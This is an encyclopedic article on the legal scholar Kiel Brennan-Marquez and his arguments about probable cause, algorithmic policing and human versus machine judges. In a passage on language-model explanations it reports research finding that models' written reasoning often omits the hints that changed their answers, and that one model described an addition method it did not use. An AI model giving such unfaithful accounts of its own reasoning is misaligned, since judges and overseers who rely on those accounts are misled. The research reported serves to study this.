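# Kiel Brennan-Marquez: legal career and work on machine judgment

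## Career, collaborators and research questions

Kiel Brennan-Marquez is the Wallace Stevens Professor of Law at the University of Connecticut. He teaches constitutional law, civil and criminal procedure, evidence, and law and technology, and he writes mainly about policing, privacy and the use of machines in legal decisions. Throughout this work he asks, in the words of UConn Law's *Kiel Brennan-Marquez*, "what, if anything, is lost" when automated systems replace human decision-makers.

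Brennan-Marquez is more interested in the objections to algorithms in courts and police departments that remain as the algorithms improve than in those that weaken. The ones that weaken include two that critics often raise, that the algorithms make mistakes and that they reproduce the prejudices in the records from which they learn. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's short biography, *Kiel Brennan-Marquez*, he studies the nature of human judgment in a world with machines "capable of outperforming human experts". He is most concerned with machine judgment, meaning a decision about a particular person's case in which a machine has the final say. A program would make machine judgments if it set prison sentences that no judge could alter, but not if it only recommended sentences to a judge.

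### Education and posts

Brennan-Marquez received a BA from Pomona College in 2008 and a law degree (JD) from Yale in 2011, according to his curriculum vitae, *Kiel Brennan-Marquez*. At Pomona he majored in religious studies and wrote a senior thesis on theories of belief and capitalism, which was the longest in the department's history according to an older UConn Today profile, also titled *Kiel Brennan-Marquez*. His interest in religion lasted, and he drew on theological debates in his February 2026 lecture marking his chair, which was about mercy, justice and artificial intelligence.

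From 2012 to 2014 he was a resident fellow of the Information Society Project, a center at Yale Law School that the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin founded in 1997 to study law and new information technologies. He then clerked in 2014–15 for Judge Shira Scheindlin of the federal trial court in Manhattan. Scheindlin is known for *Floyd v. City of New York*, the challenge to the city's "stop and frisk" program, in which police officers stopped people on the street and patted them down. In August 2013, about a year before Brennan-Marquez joined her chambers, she held the city liable for a widespread practice of stopping African-American and Latino people without adequate suspicion. She ordered a monitor, new training and record-keeping, and a pilot project with body cameras. The case is relevant to his later defense of human decision-makers because police officers themselves decided to make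 the unlawful stops.

He then held two research fellowships, at New York University from 2015 to 2017 and at Georgetown in 2017–18, and did some teaching during each. While at Georgetown he also worked as a policy and design consultant to HunchLab, a commercial program that forecast where and when crimes were likely so that police departments could plan their patrols. In *Why We Sold HunchLab*, Azavea, the small Philadelphia software firm that made the program, lists the data used in the forecasts: public reports of crime, the time of day and year, the weather, street lighting and the location of bars. The firm excluded arrests, gang status, social media and any other data about individuals because it believed the program should forecast places rather than people. ShotSpotter (2018), the gunshot-detection company that bought HunchLab that October, described a map of small cells, with advice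 for each on when to patrol, which crime to expect and what tactics to use.

HunchLab influenced where officers were when they decided whom to stop, and so indirectly whom they were likely to consider stopping. It did not make machine judgments as defined above, because an officer still made each decision.

Brennan-Marquez joined the University of Connecticut in 2018 as an associate professor and became a full professor in 2022. In the spring of 2021 he returned to Yale as a visitor to co-teach constitutional theory. From 2021 to 2024 he directed the law school's Center on Community Safety, Policing, and Inequality, a group of scholars and students who try, with the surrounding community, to put academic work on criminal justice into practice. "Too often, scholarship operates at a remove" from how criminal justice works on the ground, he says in the center's *People*. In 2025 the dean, Eboni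 Nelson, named five faculty members to professorships, and Brennan-Marquez received the Wallace Stevens chair. Stevens, a major American poet, earned his living as an insurance lawyer in Hartford, where the law school is located. Brennan-Marquez started reading him as a law student, he says in UConn Today's *Five UConn Law Faculty Members Honored with Named Professorships*.

The emphasis of his work has shifted over these years. The older UConn Today profile, from his time as an associate professor or soon after, identifies a different common theme in his work: how the legal system organizes and processes information, from surveillance to the use of data at trial. That theme fits the early articles well. In *A Modest Defense of Mind-Reading* (2013), he argued that at least some devices for reading a suspect's thoughts would not force the suspect to communicate anything. Using them would then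 not violate the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from being forced to testify against themselves, and any limits would have to come from the constitutional law of searches. Several articles between 2015 and 2018 deal with private companies that collect data and the police who want it. From 2019 onward, more of the titles concern who, or what, does the judging. He has also written plenty on other subjects, including very broad criminal laws, precedent, and the relationship between punishment and policing.

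### Co-authors

Much of the work on machines is joint, and the co-authors come from several disciplines.

Stephen Henderson is Brennan-Marquez's most frequent co-author, with five joint articles between 2018 and 2023. He is a law professor at the University of Oklahoma with a first degree in electrical engineering, and he works on criminal law, the regulation of policing and the effect of new technology on both. According to UC Davis' *Stephen Henderson*, he also helped the American Bar Association draft standards on police access to records held by third parties. Two of the joint articles concern police searches, and a third, written with Darryl Brown, is about criminal trials. The other two set out and then defend role-reversibility, the condition that the person judging and the person judged could have been in each other's place if events had gone slightly differently.

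Brennan-Marquez wrote *Strange Loops* with Karen Levy and Daniel Susser, about systems that look more human, or more automated, than they are. Levy is a sociologist and lawyer at Cornell University. According to Data & Society, she studies the use of digital technology to enforce rules and laws. Her dissertation was about the electronic monitoring of American truck drivers. Susser, whom the Knight First Amendment Institute describes as "a philosopher by training", later moved from Penn State to Cornell. He and Brennan-Marquez also wrote a 2022 essay on privacy, autonomy and markets.

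Vincent Chiao has a doctorate in philosophy and a law degree, and works mainly on the philosophy of criminal law, according to the University of Toronto's *Vincent Chiao*. His 2021 article with Brennan-Marquez is about what an algorithm should aim at when people disagree about the goal, a problem that a more accurate machine does not solve.

Earlier, Brennan-Marquez worked with Paul Kahn of Yale, who writes on constitutional theory, cultural theory and philosophy. *Statutes and Democratic Self-Authorship* (2014), which they wrote together, is about the democratic ideal that people can regard rules and judgments as constraints they impose on themselves. This ideal matters for the later work on machine judgment because it offers a standard for legal decisions other than accuracy. A rule could be wise and well applied but still fail this standard if outsiders imposed it.

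Brennan-Marquez wrote *Judging Demeanor* with Julia Simon-Kerr, a colleague at Connecticut and scholar of evidence law who studies how courts decide whom to believe. They attack the conventional view that a defendant's expression, body language and physical appearance help a jury assess guilt. They argue that such evidence invites jurors to convict people who "look like criminals" regardless of the facts of the case. It also lets members of dominant groups, knowingly or not, penalize members of other groups for failing to seem innocent. In their view, the law has it backwards when it presumes that demeanor is useful. Brennan-Marquez's defense of human judgment therefore does not imply a high opinion of how people actually judge, and it cannot rest on jurors having a special talent for reading faces.

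### The Fourth Amendment and probable cause

Readers of his articles on policing need to know some constitutional law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches and seizures, and an arrest counts as the seizure of a person. To get a warrant, officers must give a judge sworn facts that amount to probable cause, and must specifically describe the place they want to search and the people or things they want to seize. Courts have created many exceptions to the need for a warrant, such as when the person consents.

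Early decisions limited the Fourth Amendment to physical intrusions on people and property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a listening device that federal agents had attached to the outside of a telephone booth, the Supreme Court extended it to intrusions on privacy. Without this extension, the amendment would have little bearing on most electronic surveillance, since the government can usually collect someone's data without entering their house.

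Probable cause is the level of justified suspicion that US police generally need for an arrest or a search warrant. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Beck v. Ohio* (1964), officers have probable cause if the facts they knew, from reasonably trustworthy information, would lead a prudent person to believe that the suspect had committed or was committing an offense. This standard is well short of the proof needed for a conviction, but higher than the "reasonable suspicion" that courts require for a brief street stop of the kind at issue in *Floyd*.

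The *Beck* formula refers to what a prudent person would believe given the facts, but it doesn't specify how likely the offense has to be. Courts could leave both the standard and the required likelihood vague as long as the suspicion came from officers, who can usually give some reason for it. A machine might make a reliable prediction without giving any reason. In his 2017 article "Plausible Cause", Brennan-Marquez argues that such a prediction could never amount to probable cause.

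### Humans in the loop

Writers on automation often use the phrase "human in the loop", but they mean quite different things by it. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) describe a narrow usage, in which a system runs by itself in ordinary cases and a human can step in when it makes an obvious error, and a very wide one, which includes everyone who designed or programmed the system. On the wide usage, every machine has humans in the loop, so the phrase no longer distinguishes one system from another.

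Their own definition falls between the two. A machine first sorts or categorizes the cases, and a human then has some meaningful influence over what happens in particular ones. "Particular" means that the decision has a concrete effect on a specific person, so they leave out the people who write the code or label the training data. The human may be able to override the machine and grant a benefit it had denied, or may have only procedural influence, such as moving a case up or down a queue. A claim can therefore be decided by machine judgment even with a human in the loop, as when an official can speed up the claim but cannot change its result.

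Most of the difficulty lies in defining "meaningful". Brennan-Marquez and colleagues take their conception from discussion of the European Union's data protection law, which gives people certain protections against decisions based solely on automated processing. Under official guidance from 2018, an organization cannot avoid that law through token human involvement, because the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who routinely approves whatever appears on the screen does not qualify. Even a person with formal authority may lack the means to use it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues cite the two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, in which pilots who had seemed to be the humans in the loop tried to override the software and failed. They acknowledge that human involvement varies by degree in real cases, and that their yes-or-no scheme does not capture this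 variation.

As a case in which a human in the loop plainly helps, they cite a medical example from the computer scientist Rich Caruana. A machine-learning system trained on earlier patients' records sorted pneumonia patients by risk, and it rated those who also had asthma as low-risk. In the records, patients with asthma had done better than those without it because doctors had given them much better care. A hospital that relied on the system alone might have withheld that care. The system was still useful to doctors who made the final decision themselves, since a doctor knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and can disregard a score that implies otherwise.

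### Reasons that depend on results and reasons that do not

The pneumonia example supports keeping humans involved for the sake of outcomes, since they catch errors and so make decisions safer or more accurate. That reason holds only while human involvement improves outcomes. Engineers who notice the asthma problem can correct the model, or add data about the treatment each patient received, and the doctor's advantage on that point disappears. If doctors overrule a good model more often when it is right than when it is wrong, their involvement makes outcomes worse, and anyone who cares only about outcomes should want the model to decide without them.

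Other reasons for human involvement do not depend on who makes fewer mistakes. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention legitimacy and dignity as values it might serve even if it does not improve accuracy. A defendant might accept that a machine would have reached the correct verdict and still think that people should be judged by other people. Brennan-Marquez's main contributions are arguments of this type. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) call their reason "deontic", meaning that it rests on what people owe each other rather than on the resulting benefits. They mean it to hold even if machines become "demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense".

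They claim this only for "certain spheres" of judgment. Few people would insist on human discretion in routine, uncontroversial enforcement where little is at stake. *Strange Loops* adds that people may prefer a machine for some grave decisions, such as a lottery that distributes large burdens or benefits, because they don't want anyone's opinion of who deserves what to affect the outcome. Anyone arguing for human judges therefore has to explain what is special about the decisions in question.

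If human judges decided ten cases in every hundred wrongly and a machine only four, to use invented numbers, outcomes would no longer be a reason to prefer the judges. Someone could still defend human judges on grounds of dignity or legitimacy, but would have to explain to the six additional people in each hundred why they should bear a wrong decision for the sake of those values.

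## Explanation, police searches and surveillance

### The Contraband Detector

*Plausible Cause* (Brennan-Marquez, 2017) tests the meaning of probable cause on an imaginary police algorithm, the Contraband Detector, which finds homes likely to contain illegal weapons. About 30 percent of its results were right at first, and about 80 percent are now. Data scientists who audited the detector expect the rate to keep rising. The detector uses more than a hundred variables but displays only an address, and officers cannot tell which variables mattered for a given home. When it displays "285 Court St., Apt. 2L", the officers ask a judge for a search warrant and offer only the detector's success rate in support.

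If police searched a hundred of the homes the model picked out, they would find illegal weapons in about 80 and search the other 20 for nothing. That is a good record by police standards. Only 6 percent of the New York street stops that Judge Scheindlin reviewed in *Floyd* led to an arrest, though a stop requires less suspicion than a home search. If probable cause meant only a high enough probability, the judge should sign the warrant. A later model could issue the warrants itself. Brennan-Marquez calls this the Automatic Warrant Machine, and its decisions would be machine judgments.

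Brennan-Marquez thinks the judge should refuse. He argues that probable cause requires police to explain why the facts they know suggest wrongdoing. Judges use the explanation to see which constitutional and legal values a search would affect, and whether police have balanced them properly. Judges cannot do this when a prediction comes without an explanation, so he concludes that accuracy alone cannot justify a search.

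The judge in the example could ask how the auditors arrived at 80 percent and how recently they checked. But the officers would not know what was suspicious about Apartment 2L, whether some innocent fact might explain the result, or whether the tenant's religion had counted against him.

### Probability and plausibility

The argument depends on a distinction between two ways of assessing a suspicion. A suspicion is probable if it is likely to be true given the known facts. Someone can calculate that likelihood without understanding the reason for it. A suspicion is plausible if it would explain the facts well enough to be worth taking seriously alongside the other explanations.

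Plausibility and probability usually go together, but Brennan-Marquez gives an example of each without the other. In the first, Evan, a healthy 18-year-old with heart palpitations, reads about Marfan syndrome, a tissue disorder associated with long, thin limbs, and notices that he is much lankier than his parents. Only two or three people in 10,000 have the syndrome, so Evan probably doesn't, but the diagnosis fits the facts well enough to justify calling a doctor. In the second example, 80 percent of homes found using ten times the average amount of electricity have contained drug operations, so the next such home probably does too. But if police know only the electricity reading, they cannot compare that explanation with innocent ones, such as a resident who runs a computer server. To make the comparison, he says, an observer must know the facts behind the inference, be able to trace how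 they led to it, and have enough of them to suggest more than one explanation.

He finds this approach in the Supreme Court's decisions. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police with a warrant to search a tavern for heroin also searched the customers and found heroin on one of them. The Court ruled the search of that man unlawful because the officers knew nothing about him except that he was there. Brennan-Marquez thinks the police would have lost even if they had had a study showing that 51 percent of the tavern's weekday-afternoon customers had links to drugs. The Court had no such study to consider, and he accepts that the decision can also be read as a doubt about accuracy.

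*United States v. Sokolow* (1989) reached the opposite result. Drug agents stopped a man who had spent more than 20 hours flying from Honolulu to Miami and back for a visit of about 48 hours. He had paid cash from a wad of $20 bills, checked no luggage, looked nervous and seemed to be using an alias. The Court agreed that each fact was consistent with innocent travel but found the combination suspicious enough to justify the stop. Brennan-Marquez suggests that the Court might have accepted the innocent explanation if it had been Super Bowl weekend in Miami.

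Drug-sniffing dogs are an awkward case for Brennan-Marquez because courts accept their alerts even though dogs cannot explain them. He answers that an officer sees the alert happen and can judge whether something misled the dog. One federal court rejected an alert by a well-trained dog mostly because of sweltering heat and the novelty of the situation. By contrast, the Contraband Detector produces an address with no surrounding scene for the officer to check.

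Christopher Slobogin and Jane Bambauer reject the whole distinction, arguing that all evidence is statistical, including evidence that seems to concern one person. An officer who infers from a weaving car that the driver is drunk is relying on what usually makes cars weave. Brennan-Marquez largely concedes this about individual pieces of evidence. He replies that a suspicion is particular to one person because of the way the pieces fit together into an account of what that person did.

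### What judges do with explanations

Even if courts have always asked for explanations, they may have done so only because explanations kept police roughly accurate. If so, a machine that was more accurate without explanations would remove the reason for requiring them. Brennan-Marquez therefore has to show what other purpose explanations serve.

Some of his examples involve information that is predictive but constitutionally sensitive. In *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors at a sentencing hearing had wrongly used the defendant's membership in the Aryan Brotherhood, a white supremacist prison gang, as evidence of bad character. Membership surely suggests something about character, but the prosecutors had shown only that the defendant held abstract beliefs, which the First Amendment protects. If the Contraband Detector relied heavily on political membership,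 or on zip codes that closely track race, a judge should examine its results more strictly. The judge can do that only after learning which variables the detector used.

Other examples concern police power. Suppose the detector lists a thousand homes in New York, of which 800 contain illegal weapons. Police would probably search only some of them. They would be certain of getting a warrant for any home they picked, and no judge would review how they chose. The detector would therefore give officers more discretion, even though it seems to replace their hunches. The success rate also does not show whom the detector finds. It could be right 80 percent of the time whether it picked out people involved in street crime or members of gun-rights groups who refuse on principle to register their weapons. The public might care a great deal which group the police were pursuing.

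His argument about fair notice is less convincing. He says people should have some idea of what conduct will bring police to their door, and the detector gives them none. Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar who published a response to the article, objects that the constitutional rule against vague laws entitles people to know which acts are crimes, not which innocent acts look like crimes. If police published a list of those innocent acts, people might give them up to avoid suspicion.

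Brennan-Marquez admits that most decisions about suspicion raise none of these concerns, and that machines could conceivably make those decisions. But nobody can reliably identify them in advance, so a judge has to be able to examine every decision.

### Prudence and intelligence

Brennan-Marquez doubts it would work to train the machine to weigh constitutional values along with accuracy, as a supporter of automation might propose. He has no doubt, though, that computers will surpass people in analytic power, so he thinks that saying machines are not yet clever enough to judge is a weak and temporary argument.

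In his view, judges offer prudence, an idea he takes from the constitutional scholar Alexander Bickel. A prudent judge can settle a conflict between values in a particular case when no general rule settles it. There is no formula for how narrowly police must limit their use of a suspect's associations, or for how much notice makes policing lawful instead of arbitrary. Even if such formulas existed, he adds, people would have to express them in formal terms before a machine could apply them, and the long history of the common law suggests how hard that would be.

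That last point is the weakest part of the argument. The designers of a machine-learning system do not have to write out its rules, because the system derives them from examples, as the Contraband Detector did. A system trained on many thousands of past rulings might imitate the way judges balance values without anyone stating how they do it. Brennan-Marquez could answer that no one should accept such a ruling without knowing the reasons for it. That is reasonable, but it relies on the need for explanation, so prudence adds little to the argument.

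### Selbst's response

In *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, Selbst (2017) finds Brennan-Marquez's account of probable cause convincing but objects to his account of machines, which Selbst thinks depends on a device that could not exist.

Selbst argues that real systems are seldom so mysterious. Even if nobody can follow all the calculations, investigators can change the inputs and see what happens to the output, and they can ask the engineers where the training data came from. Such systems also use context, he argues. If a detector's inputs include whether an address is a house or an apartment, its estimate will change when police supply that fact. The electricity example overlooks this too. A well-built system would also use other facts that distinguish a drug operation from a computer server, and its estimate would fall when those facts pointed to a server. In his view, this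 is how a machine compares a guilty explanation with innocent ones.

He also thinks that a demand for "an explanation" is too vague, and that courts should ask specific questions. An auditor can test whether a system discriminates by race, for example, by varying race while holding the other variables constant, with adjustments for variables that are related to each other. Courts already take a similar approach to anonymous tips, looking for signs that a tip is reliable without insisting on knowing how the tipster learned of the crime. The law does not always require reasons, since juries give none.

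Selbst also reads *Sokolow* differently. In his view, the Court listed several facts and decided that together they were suspicious, without requiring the agents to explain why that combination indicates drug trafficking. A machine that reached the same result from the same facts would have lacked only the justices' intuition that the combination was suspicious. He regards that intuition as much the same as the machine's pattern-finding.

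He still wants judges involved, because a machine can use only the facts it receives. A judge could notice, for example, that nobody had given the machine information about the Super Bowl. This reason depends on results, so it weakens as machines receive more information.

Both writers accept that police owe the judge an explanation and that accuracy alone is not enough. Selbst agrees that "the data says so" is an unsatisfactory reason for a search. The claim that a complex machine's prediction prevents judicial review is too general. It holds when nobody is allowed to test the machine, such as when a company protects it as a trade secret, and when police present only a success rate.

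Testing may not give judges everything they need, however. An audit could show that race had little effect on the detector's results across the city, but that would not explain why it flagged Apartment 2L. Investigators could learn more by changing the facts about that apartment one at a time. To use invented numbers, if removing the record of a single purchase lowered the estimate from 80 percent to 30, police could investigate that purchase and the tenant could dispute it. If the estimate depended on small contributions from a hundred variables, the judge might have no account of the tenant's conduct to compare with an innocent one. Brennan-Marquez would refuse the warrant in that case. Selbst doubts that the Fourth Amendment requires anyone to explain the whole calculation.

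### Explanations from language models

The Contraband Detector produces no reasons, but a modern language model can generate fluent ones for almost anything. A police department could ask one to choose a home to search and draft the warrant application. Whether that would satisfy Brennan-Marquez depends partly on whether the stated reasons produced the choice.

Research from 2025 suggests that they often are not. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39 percent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also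 at Anthropic, traced the internal steps by which a smaller Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones column and carrying the 1. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the percentages may be different for them.

An unfaithful explanation could still help a judge. If it cited frequent late-night visitors to Apartment 2L, police could check whether the visits had happened, and the judge could consider whether parties would explain them equally well. But the judge could not rely on it to find out whether the tenant's race or politics had influenced the choice, which is one of Brennan-Marquez's main reasons for wanting explanations. Selbst's method of changing the inputs is more useful here because it does not depend on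 the model's explanation. Chen and colleagues used a version of this method when they added the hints.

Police officers' explanations have a similar weakness. Selbst suspects that officers, too, respond to many factors and then give the court a simpler account. In *Floyd*, Judge Scheindlin found that "furtive movements", a reason officers often gave for stops, was vague, and that unconscious racial bias could affect what an officer saw as furtive. A judge who distrusts a machine's stated reasons therefore has grounds to distrust an officer's, and an officer's decision is harder than a machine's to rerun with one fact changed.

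### Limits on surveillance

A duty to explain restrains police only if explanations take some effort to produce. In *Search and Seizure Budgets*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023) argue that explanations are becoming too easy to produce. Legislatures have made so many minor acts criminal, and police can search so much data, that officers could connect almost anyone to some crime through a plausible chain of inference. This is a serious problem for the 2017 article, which relied on plausibility to keep police in check. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson compare the result to the writs of assistance that British officers used in the American colonies to search wherever they suspected smuggled goods. They propose adding to the existing requirements a cap on the total number of searches and seizures that a police department may carry out in a given period. Departments could save or borrow part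 of their allowance, which would grow in emergencies. They concede that choosing the number is "easier said than done" because conditions vary from place to place. The cap does little if a department can easily obtain more searches, but without them some serious crimes may go uninvestigated. The cap also does not determine who will be searched, so a department could stay within it and still concentrate its searches on one neighborhood.

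Much of the data that police search comes from private companies and individuals, but the Fourth Amendment has long been held to bind only the government and its agents. Under the private search doctrine, police may generally use what a private party found without their direction. In *United States v. Jarrett* (2003), a federal appeals court let the government use information from a computer hacker, even though an agent had thanked him for earlier help and told him that he was available if the hacker had more. "The Constitutional Limits of Private Surveillance" (2018), according to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's later summary, argued that data which private parties collect and share with police should be subject to Fourth Amendment scrutiny. Any such proposal has to address the amendment's limit to government action, which Gray (2024) challenges directly. According to Friedman's (2025) response,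 Gray argues in part that the framers meant to restrain private searches too, which is why the text does not say that the amendment applies only to the government. Courts can also regulate the police without regulating the company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of location records held by a phone company. The police in that case had demanded the records, and the problem is harder when a company volunteers its data.

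In their 2022 essay *Privacy, Autonomy, and the Dissolution of Markets*, Brennan-Marquez and Susser ask what kind of economy would need less of this data. They argue that platforms such as Amazon and Facebook undermine the freedom that defenders of markets used to promise. In an ordinary market, prices let people coordinate without knowing much about each other, whereas platforms watch their users and try to influence them. Many critics want stronger privacy laws that would bring back ordinary markets. Brennan-Marquez and Susser classify economies by whether they rely on markets and whether they promote freedom, and they recommend also considering an economy that promotes freedom without markets, in which computers would help plan production and distribution. They expect computers to be capable of the calculations. It is harder to find out what people want, which purchases reveal in a market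 and surveillance reveals on a platform. Daniel Saros has proposed a public online catalog in which consumers would register their needs in advance and earn discounts for predicting them accurately, but Brennan-Marquez and Susser point out that these discounts would create another kind of market. People would need other reasons to keep the planners informed, including trust that the plan served goals they had chosen democratically. Brennan-Marquez and Susser warn that without this trust, an attempt at free planning could turn into an economy run by surveillance, with neither markets nor freedom.

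## Role-reversibility and mercy as reasons for human judges

### The courts of 2049

A machine that gave good reasons for its decisions might satisfy the demand for explanation in "Plausible Cause". In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) look for a reason to keep human judges even if such a machine existed. They imagine a court system in 2049 whose machines decide cases more accurately and consistently than people. They set aside people's ability to catch machines' errors, which they expect to matter less over time, and ask what else such a court would lack.

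They reported that most experts at the time expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century. Some forecasts are now much shorter, while other forecasters expect a longer wait. No machine will have the final say in a trial until people change the law to allow it, but lawmakers may face that question well before 2049.

### Judgment as self-rule

The argument starts from the ideal of self-authorship, which Brennan-Marquez had earlier explored with Kahn. The ideal is easiest to see in legislation, since citizens elect the legislators, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also apply it to verdicts and sentences. In their account, a juror should be able to say that the verdict enforces limits all citizens have placed on themselves, and that someone else happens to be on trial today. The defendant should be able to say that citizens do their own judging, and that someone else happens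 to be doing it today.

Neither could honestly say this unless each could have been in the other's place. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call this condition role-reversibility and present it as a form of democratic equality. The machines of 2049 do not meet it, because no court can put them on trial. They conclude that a judgment loses something of value when a machine has the final say, even if the judgment is correct.

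Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also make the psychological claim that people who could be defendants themselves take the decision more seriously and keep in mind how it looks to the defendant. They call this a "there but for the grace of god" dynamic. Researchers could in principle measure whether this vulnerability makes judges more careful, and a well-built machine might be just as careful without it. The claim about self-rule does not depend on what judges feel, so the argument for human judges must rest mostly on that claim once machines get better results.

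### Monarchs, jurors and robots

Role-reversibility requires that the judge could have been the defendant and that the defendant could have been the judge. A monarch who tries subjects but whom no court can try fails the first requirement, however wise the monarch's decisions are. A caste system in which only members of the upper caste may be judges fails the second, because a lower-caste defendant could never have been the judge. This is true even if everyone has to obey the law and the judges can be put on trial themselves.

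Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example of role-reversible judgment is the criminal jury. They value jurors for responding "as humans, not as officials". Even when a judge would have reached the same verdict, they argue, a jury makes the legal system recognize what judgment does to people and makes the trial a democratic act. Their argument does not require jurors to have a better sense of right and wrong than judges, and they do not claim that anyone created the jury to make judgment role-reversible. In a favorable review in the online journal Jotwell, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale found them "particularly insightful" on the need for democracy in applying the law.

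One of their own footnotes complicates the example by noting that federal law bars people with felony charges or convictions from juries. Everyone on trial for a felony in federal court is therefore ineligible to serve on a federal jury at that time, and most of those convicted will stay ineligible. This makes it harder for a defendant to become a juror than for a juror to become a defendant.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that the test concerns what would have happened if events had gone slightly differently, and that most defendants could have served on a jury before they were charged. That reply is fair for someone with no record, but weaker for someone with a twenty-year-old conviction, whose past would have to be very different. It is also weak for noncitizens, who can be tried in federal court but cannot serve on federal juries. In a neighborhood where many people have convictions,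 excluding them removes from the jury pool many of the people whose lives most resemble the defendant's.

Professional judges are further than jurors from the ideal of role-reversibility. Prosecutors can charge a judge with a crime, but a defendant could have been the judge only after law school, a legal career and an appointment or election. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson accept that existing courts may fail their test. A supporter of machine judges could then ask why falling a little further short should matter so much, if courts that already fall far short still deserve to continue. The best answer is that a machine fails the test completely because it could never be a defendant, while a judge could, however unlikely that is.

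Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also accept that other values can outweigh role-reversibility. A society might reasonably choose machine judges if they prevented enough wrongful convictions, although it would still lose role-reversibility.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson do not think that being human matters in itself. They suggest, for "the sci-fi enthusiasts among us", that the legal system will be ready for robot judges and jurors when it has robot defendants. Making software liable to prosecution would not be enough to meet this condition. American prosecutors already charge corporations with crimes, but that does not mean a corporation could sit on a jury. The robot would need to have something to lose. Pasquale points out in Jotwell that engineers could program a robot to look remorseful on its way to jail, but that this would only simulate remorse.

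### If people write the rules

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson reject the suggestion that citizens could author a machine's judgments by writing the rules it applies. They argue that if writing the rules were enough, it would not matter who applied them, and a democracy could hand its criminal trials to a monarch who followed the legislature's code. Anyone who objects to that must care about who applies the rules as well as who writes them.

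But people may object to the monarch for reasons that do not apply to a machine. Monarchs rank above everyone else and can favor their friends and punish their critics, whereas a machine has no rank or friends. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) use this difference to reach nearly the opposite conclusion about equality. They draw on theories in which people are free and equal when nobody dominates or ranks above anybody else. They argue that replacing officials' discretion with automated systems brings a society closer to that ideal, because citizens no longer depend on an official's will. Their argument rests on the assumption that nobody can secretly adjust the machine to suit themselves. A defendant might well question that assumption by asking, as Pasquale imagines, who programmed the machine and what they were paid.

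Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) makes a more general objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, arguing that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. Human judges who are safe from the law may become careless or treat defendants as inferiors, so a democracy needs its human judges to be vulnerable to it. If a machine had neither fault, requiring it to be vulnerable would serve no purpose.

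Brennan-Marquez and Henderson had already said that role-reversibility has intrinsic value even if it does not make decisions more accurate. That does not fully answer the objection, because role-reversibility might serve ends other than accuracy. They need an example of a judge who is fair, careful and nobody's superior, but who could not have been the defendant, and whose judgments still seem to lack something.

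Foreign judges come close to being human judges without role-reversibility, since they usually don't live under the law they apply. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London is still the final court of appeal for several Caribbean countries, and most of its judges live under British law. Barbados replaced it in 2005 with the Caribbean Court of Justice. Supporters of such a change often appeal to self-government, which they can do without criticizing the London judges' rulings. This suggests that people care who judges them even when the results are good. It is weaker evidence that they care about role-reversibility. Given colonial history, it is hard to separate that concern from objections to being ranked below the judges, and the regional court also has judges from other countries. People may care more about having judges from their community than about having judges who could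 have been defendants in the same court.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) does not support AI judges either. The paper, *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines a creature that can predict every word a human judge would write, using only patterns in earlier texts. The creature takes over the judge's job and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why he ought to pay, it can say only that certain arrangements of words regularly go with certain others, which doesn't answer his question. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that any AI that works from statistical correlations has this defect, even if nobody could tell its rulings from a good judge's.

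A skeptic could reply that a human judge's brain is also a physical system that produces words. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that social scientists can explain human rulings by their causes, but thinks people expect judges to have a different kind of reason, one that at least tries to justify the result. The dispute is over whether a machine could have such reasons. If it could not, courts should refuse AI judges even in a society with robot defendants, and role-reversibility would not be needed to exclude them.

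### Mercy

On December 22, 2023, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez published a sequel in the journal that published Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection. They argue that role-reversibility also facilitates mercy, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy is "impossible, even in principle, to automate".

Mercy here means leniency that the person does not deserve and that legal rules cannot fully explain. *Mercy in Context*, an article in the Texas Law Review, discusses a typical case. A court has convicted a woman of premeditated murder, and the law requires a fifty-year sentence. Her lawyer asks for a shorter one because she once earned a military medal for bravery. The medal has nothing to do with the crime, and the sentencing rules do not mention it.

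A judge who can imagine being in the dock may be readier to see a defendant as more than her crime. Van Grunsven (2026) gives a related reason for keeping human judges in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*. She argues that seeing another person justly takes continual effort, and that meeting a defendant face to face can prompt a judge to notice things that no category or data point captures. But having a human judge does not guarantee this. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 led to federal sentencing rules so mechanical that officials wrote a simple computer program to apply them. Human judges still imposed the sentences, but they had much less room for mercy.

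Mercy also does not require role-reversibility, which at most makes mercy more likely. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez place their idea in a tradition that includes the Roman philosopher Seneca, but Seneca addressed *On Mercy* to the emperor Nero and described mercy as the leniency of a superior toward an inferior. For centuries, monarchs pardoned people who could never have been monarchs.

It is less obvious why a machine could not shorten the sentence of the woman with the medal. Its designers could tell it to consider military service, or it could learn to do so from past cases in which judges did. But the consistency that makes the courts of 2049 attractive would require giving every decorated veteran the same reduction. Later defendants could then claim it as their due, and it would no longer be mercy. Adding random variation would not help, because a reduction given by chance is not mercy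 either.

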